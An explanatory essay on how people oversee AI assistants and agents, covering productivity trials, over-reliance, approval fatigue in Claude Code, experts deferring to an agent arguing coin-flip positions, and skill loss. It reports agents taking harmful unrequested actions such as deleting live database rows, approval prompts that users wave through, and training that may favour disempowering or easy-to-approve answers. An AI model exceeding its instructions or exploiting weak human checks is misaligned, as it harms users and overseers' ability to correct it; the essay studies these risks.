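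The slowdown finding is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these figures unreliable and think the true gain is probably larger.

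Their main reason is that people had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part because they would be randomly barred from using AI on half of their tasks. One programmer from the first trial was torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it would have saved the most time. Lower pay also put people off. And some programmers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

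With any co-pilot, a user who delegates a task may wait longer for the result but spend less of her own time on it. An experiment that records only how long the task took would miss that.

Self-reports remain hard to trust. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Part of this gap may be real, because people use AI for tasks that would have taken a long time by hand but were never worth much, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table. The sales manager could add 20 charts to her report in ten minutes and feel very productive without telling the board anything new.

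METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them overcorrect. METR knows of no study other than its 2025 trial that has compared the same people's estimated and actual results on the same measure, so it is unclear whether users of today's much better tools still overestimate them by as much.

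A newer design avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6. The pilot compared models rather than degrees of control, but researchers could use the same method to compare people who steer an agent with people who hand it the task and leave. They could also ask participants how well they thought they had done, to measure both perceived and actual performance.

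## Over-reliance: why users stop checking, and what makes them check

A user who misjudges how well an assistant works will also misjudge how closely to check it. Suppose the sales manager spends half an hour each week comparing her assistant's report with the sales records. One report in 50 contains a serious error, and she catches half of those errors, so she finds an error in about one report in 100. After 30 weeks, there is a 74% chance that she has found none. If one report in five contained a serious error, that chance would be 4%.

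By then she has spent 15 hours checking the reports, and as far as she can tell, they are fine. She also overestimates how reliable the assistant is, because a report with an error she missed looks the same to her as a correct one. She starts reading only the summary and the charts, and later she opens the report only to forward it. She can still edit every line, but when the assistant wrongly attributes the results from the month of the warehouse fire to pricing, she forwards the report to the board without noticing the error.

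Checking less is sometimes reasonable. A user who checks an AI's work for half an hour a week and catches one serious error every two years spends about 50 hours on checking for each one. That is too long if she could fix the error in an afternoon, but it may be worthwhile if the error could mislead the board into closing a branch. However, her attention depends on how often she finds errors, and hardly at all on how much harm the next one would do.

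Agents make checking more work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a careful user would have to follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the instructions it gives those tools and its changes of plan, all of which appear faster than anyone can read. People therefore rely on signs they can judge quickly. In research that Mitchell and colleagues review, users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automatic tests. People keep using such shortcuts because they often work. But language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so users still need to check fluent answers.

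### When a better assistant gets less checking

Research on aircraft, ships, cars and industrial plants has found that people watch unreliable automation closely and catch more of its failures, but relax as it improves. Banks and colleagues concluded in 2018 that automation is "most dangerous" when it behaves reliably most of the time. An imperfect system can therefore become more accurate while the people checking it catch a smaller share of its errors. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect the manager's reports.

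| Errors in 1,000 reports | Share she catches | Errors that reach the board |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 20 | 10% | 18 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

When the assistant's errors fall from 50 to 20, almost twice as many get past her, because she has nearly stopped checking. When it makes only one error in 1,000 reports, she checks nothing, but this does little harm. The danger lies in between, where the assistant is good enough to trust but still wrong often enough to do harm. The size of that danger depends on how sharply her checking declines as the assistant improves. If she still caught 60% of the 20 errors, only eight would reach the board, and the better assistant would be an improvement.

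If errors are serious, this reasoning leaves designers three options. They can wait until the system is far more reliable than a person. They can offer a tool so plainly imperfect that nobody trusts it blindly, which makes sense only if the tool has information the user lacks. Or they can automate only the parts of the task that software does almost perfectly and leave the user with real work in the rest.

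In 2018, New Zealand's accident insurer planned to divide the work this way between software and staff for its two million claims a year. The software could accept a simple claim, such as one for stitching a cut, but could not decline any. It passed doubtful claims to staff, who did not have to monitor the easy ones.

Dividing the work is risky if the automated part still needs watching. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people overlook automation failures most when they have other tasks at the same time. Experts were as prone to this as novices, and long practice did not eliminate it. A manager who is busy writing her half of the report may therefore miss a mistake in the assistant's half.

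### How closely people read approval prompts

An approval prompt is supposed to bring the user's attention back when it matters. If prompts come too often, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of prompts about single actions.

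A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands and someone who read every prompt might approve just as many. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, since most of its paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly get through more prompts, which may explain some of that drop. The second AI model that checks commands in auto mode blocked about the same share however long the session lasted.

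Users pay more attention to plans, and reject 39% of those the agent submits. They can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, whereas approving a command often requires technical judgment. A rejection may also just be a request for changes. Still, the comparison suggests that people are willing to use a veto if they are asked rarely and can answer the question.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off at least some permission prompts, either by using the mode that skips them all or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts. People who use it at least know that they aren't reviewing the agent's actions, while someone who clicks through 50 prompts may think she is.

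Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may be more likely to choose manual approval. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

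### When experts take the agent's side

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested for Anthropic whether experts keep control of judgment calls, where their experience counts most. They gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, data about a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst worked with Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory programme helped the farms and recommend whether to expand it or close it.

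*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options. The analysts had to decide whether to measure harvests per hectare or relative to operating costs, whether to assess all the member farms or only those in the programme, how to compare farms, and how to weight them. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

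On the four choices, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if it favoured the alternative. The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the earlier choices largely settled the outcome. Using only the results of the coin flips, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common one. They had not planned this last analysis in advance.

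The German news site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already chosen a side, they switched in 60% of cases. Nobody suspected that the agent had been assigned its opinions.

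Neither option was wrong, so the experiment measures deference rather than over-reliance, and deference may do no harm in a single analysis. The agent also seems to have been useful. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who let the agent choose between two reasonable options and avoided a serious error was better off overall.

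The harm from over-reliance appears when many people rely on the same agent. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preferences picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams analyse the same programme with that agent and reach the same conclusion, their agreement looks like ten independent confirmations but may come mostly from the model's tendencies.

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent anywhere. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. This is less direct evidence that the analysts didn't notice the agent's influence than headlines suggested, because people asked why they chose something usually give a reason and leave out who first suggested it, as they would if a colleague had persuaded them. Herdagdelen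 and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

Other research gives reason to doubt experts who say they judge independently. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. Most students admitted being influenced, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

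The setting may have made deference more likely than in ordinary work. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, the data were artificial, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The sales manager knows her own company, so she should be harder to sway about the cause of a bad month than about how to weight a regression.

### Whether users keep the skills that checking requires

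Users need to understand the work to check it, and people who delegate from the start may never learn enough to do so. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior programmers. They all had to complete two tasks with a Python library they did not know, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library.

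People who used the assistant scored 50% on average, and those who worked without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code, the skill they would most need to check an assistant's work. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved was small partly because some of them spent a long time writing requests.

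How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. Those who had it write all the code, drifted into doing so, or kept asking it to fix their errors averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Three other approaches went with scores of 65% or more:

- having the assistant write the code, then asking questions until they understood it
- asking for code and an explanation together
- asking only about concepts and writing the code themselves

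People who asked only about concepts were also the second fastest group, after those who delegated everything. But each pattern describes between two and seven people, and they chose it themselves, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers or keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment measures what people learned in about an hour and cannot show how skills change over years of use.

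An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students supports the idea that an assistant's design makes a difference. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice and others a version that offered hints from teachers and withheld the answers. Both groups did much better during practice than a third group, which had no chatbot. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the third group, while those who had used the version with hints scored about the same as it.

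*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that across controlled experiments, AI help can improve people's current work but leave them no more able, or less able, to do it alone, depending on the design. It also warns that this does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. The experiments that can measure learning are small, and usage data from millions of people show only what they produce with the assistant.

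*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tries to bridge that gap by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. It looks in their practice records for a pattern that suggests AI use. Users who showed this pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, except those who had qualified for two elite contests that forbid AI. This is probably because such contests select people who use AI to practise better rather than to do the practice for them. The study had to infer who used AI, and users may have turned to AI because they were losing interest in practice.

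Losing a skill weakens users' control when they need that skill to judge the assistant's work. The manager can forget how to build a chart and still judge the report. But if she stops following the weekly sales figures, she no longer knows what a normal March looks like, the knowledge that would have made her doubt the assistant's explanation.

### Satisfied users who hand over their judgment

In private life, people can hand over decisions that matter more than a report. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, using a language model to rate them. They searched for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less in charge of her own life. Anthropic illustrates them with a person deciding whether to quit her job:

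- Her beliefs become less accurate, for example because the assistant misleads her about which other jobs would suit her.
- Her value judgments stop being her own, as when she starts to weigh titles and pay above the creative work she cares about.
- Her actions no longer fit her values, as when she sends a cover letter by the assistant that leaves out her real motives.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, such as "wait 3-4 hours". They seemed to send the texts with little or no change. Some users later regretted messages the assistant had drafted, and one wrote that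 "it wasn't me".

These rates measure risk, because the researchers could see only the conversation and usually could not tell what the person believed beforehand or did afterwards. The researchers also do not count all deference as a loss, since someone who asks for advice, agrees with it and acts on it may be following her own values.

To find out how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. However, Anthropic notes that people tended to give poor ratings when they appeared to have acted on what the assistant told them, so a user might be pleased with a message at first but unhappy after sending it.

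When satisfaction is used to judge co-pilots, it therefore matters when users are asked for a rating. A rating at the end of a session can be high because the assistant made a decision the user should have made. Few people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

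Developers who train models on such ratings may make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts what people will like and is used to train assistants. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar cycle with agents, though they do not show that it has happened. A tired user could approve a confident summary without reading it, the developer could count the approval as a success, and training could then produce more summaries that are easy to approve.

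### Making people think first

The best-known remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to wait for the advice, click to see it, or make a first choice without it, which they could then change. Buçinca and colleagues call these obstacles cognitive forcing.

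People who faced one of the obstacles followed wrong advice less often than those who only got an explanation, although they still followed it fairly often. The obstacles helped mainly people who enjoy thinking hard. People also liked the system less with the obstacles, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chooses designs by asking users which they prefer would therefore tend to reject the safest one. More involvement made people less satisfied here, unlike the power to correct a forecast, which people could use or ignore.

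The analysts in the 2026 experiment might have benefited from deciding first, because the agent usually gave its view before they had formed one. KIberblick suggests that users write down their own view before typing a request, and ask for the best case for the other side. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the user's view and present the opposing case without being prompted. Neither has tested whether this works. Analysts who had already taken a side still changed it in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, so forming an opinion first offers only partial protection, and changing it is sometimes right.

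Another remedy is for the assistant to express doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people answers to medical questions from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. These phrases help only if they appear where the assistant is more likely to be wrong. If every answer included one, people would soon learn to ignore them. The assistant would also leave them out when it was unaware of a fact that made its answer wrong.

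Explanations are less dependable than they seem. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users rarely study them closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or lead users to trust the system more than they should. In the experiment with the analysts, the agent gave honest, well-argued reasons, and people repeated them.

### Prompts, planted errors and rest

Developers can also save the user's attention for decisions that need it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, automating checks that don't require judgment, and having the user review each finished piece of work all at once. Anthropic's figures on plans and single actions support this, although they come from ordinary use rather than an experiment that varied when the prompts appeared.

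For decisions that do reach the user, Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering several options instead of one to accept or reject, and adding a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" If the manager were asked this about the cause of a weak month, she would have to think before answering. If she were asked it 40 times a day, she would learn to type something and move on.

They also propose planting known errors to see whether the user catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. This could give the manager a reason to keep checking, because she would find errors more often. If a colleague put a false figure into one report in ten and she caught half of those, her chance of finding nothing in 30 weeks would fall from 74% to about 16%. She would also learn how much she misses. But someone would have to remove the planted errors before the report went out, and the time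 she spent finding them would offset some of the time the assistant saved.

Employers could also monitor how people review, for example by checking whether they spend less and less time on each decision while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to meet the measure without reviewing properly, such as by leaving a page open for two minutes. They also propose enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks, training them to notice when their attention slips, and having them regularly work without AI to keep their skills.

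Asking a second person to review important actions may help less than expected. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that people who share a monitoring task tend to make less effort, each counting on the other. A second reviewer is probably more useful if she answers a different question or forms her view before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that collects these measures from research on older technology and on office AI, but does not test them in combination. Many of the measures also assume an employer who can organise shifts and training, so they do not help the owner of the online shop, who works alone. She could most easily set a few hard limits on what her agent may do and make a habit of deciding what she wants before she asks.

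Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. This second argument is weaker than the first, since experienced users of Claude Code do seem to have changed how they supervise it.

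Another objection is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated AI that needs no oversight, and that users want different, sometimes conflicting things. The objection may prove right for routine work, where checking hardly matters (last row of the table above). It is weaker for decisions that depend on what the user wants.

### Who is responsible when the user approves an error

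If the manager approves a report that gives the wrong cause for a bad month, the board will reasonably hold her responsible, because she presented it and somebody has to correct it and deal with the consequences. But she deserves blame for the error only if she had a realistic chance of noticing it.

Accountability can make people more careful. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, although Parasuraman and Manzey did not consider the result conclusive. A rule that excused users from every error they approved would remove a reason to check. But liability will not help the shop's owner understand a command to change her payment database.

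According to Mitchell and colleagues, the burden of checking AI output now falls almost entirely on users. Products tell users to check the output but give them few means of doing so. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and the organisations that introduce AI to share the burden. A developer whose own tests show that most people approve a plainly dangerous command has little reason to treat a click as an informed decision, and neither does an employer whose output targets leave no time for review. By switching to automatic checks, Anthropic acknowledges that clicks are poor evidence of informed decisions, but a user who sees no prompts has even less chance of stopping the dangerous commands that those checks miss.

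Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an AI's work should not benefit from the approval. This conflicts with the idea of a co-pilot, where the user approves the work and also wants it finished. That wish is harmless for a draft, but for a payment or a legal filing it is a good argument for a second check by someone else.

Organisations also treat a signature as evidence that a person has used independent judgment. An experiment in which coin flips settled most of the experts' choices weakens that evidence. KIberblick advises teams to decide which questions need a human opinion and to set aside time for them. Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions. By that standard, the manager can sign a report she hardly wrote if she can tell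 the board why March was weak and which other explanations she considered.
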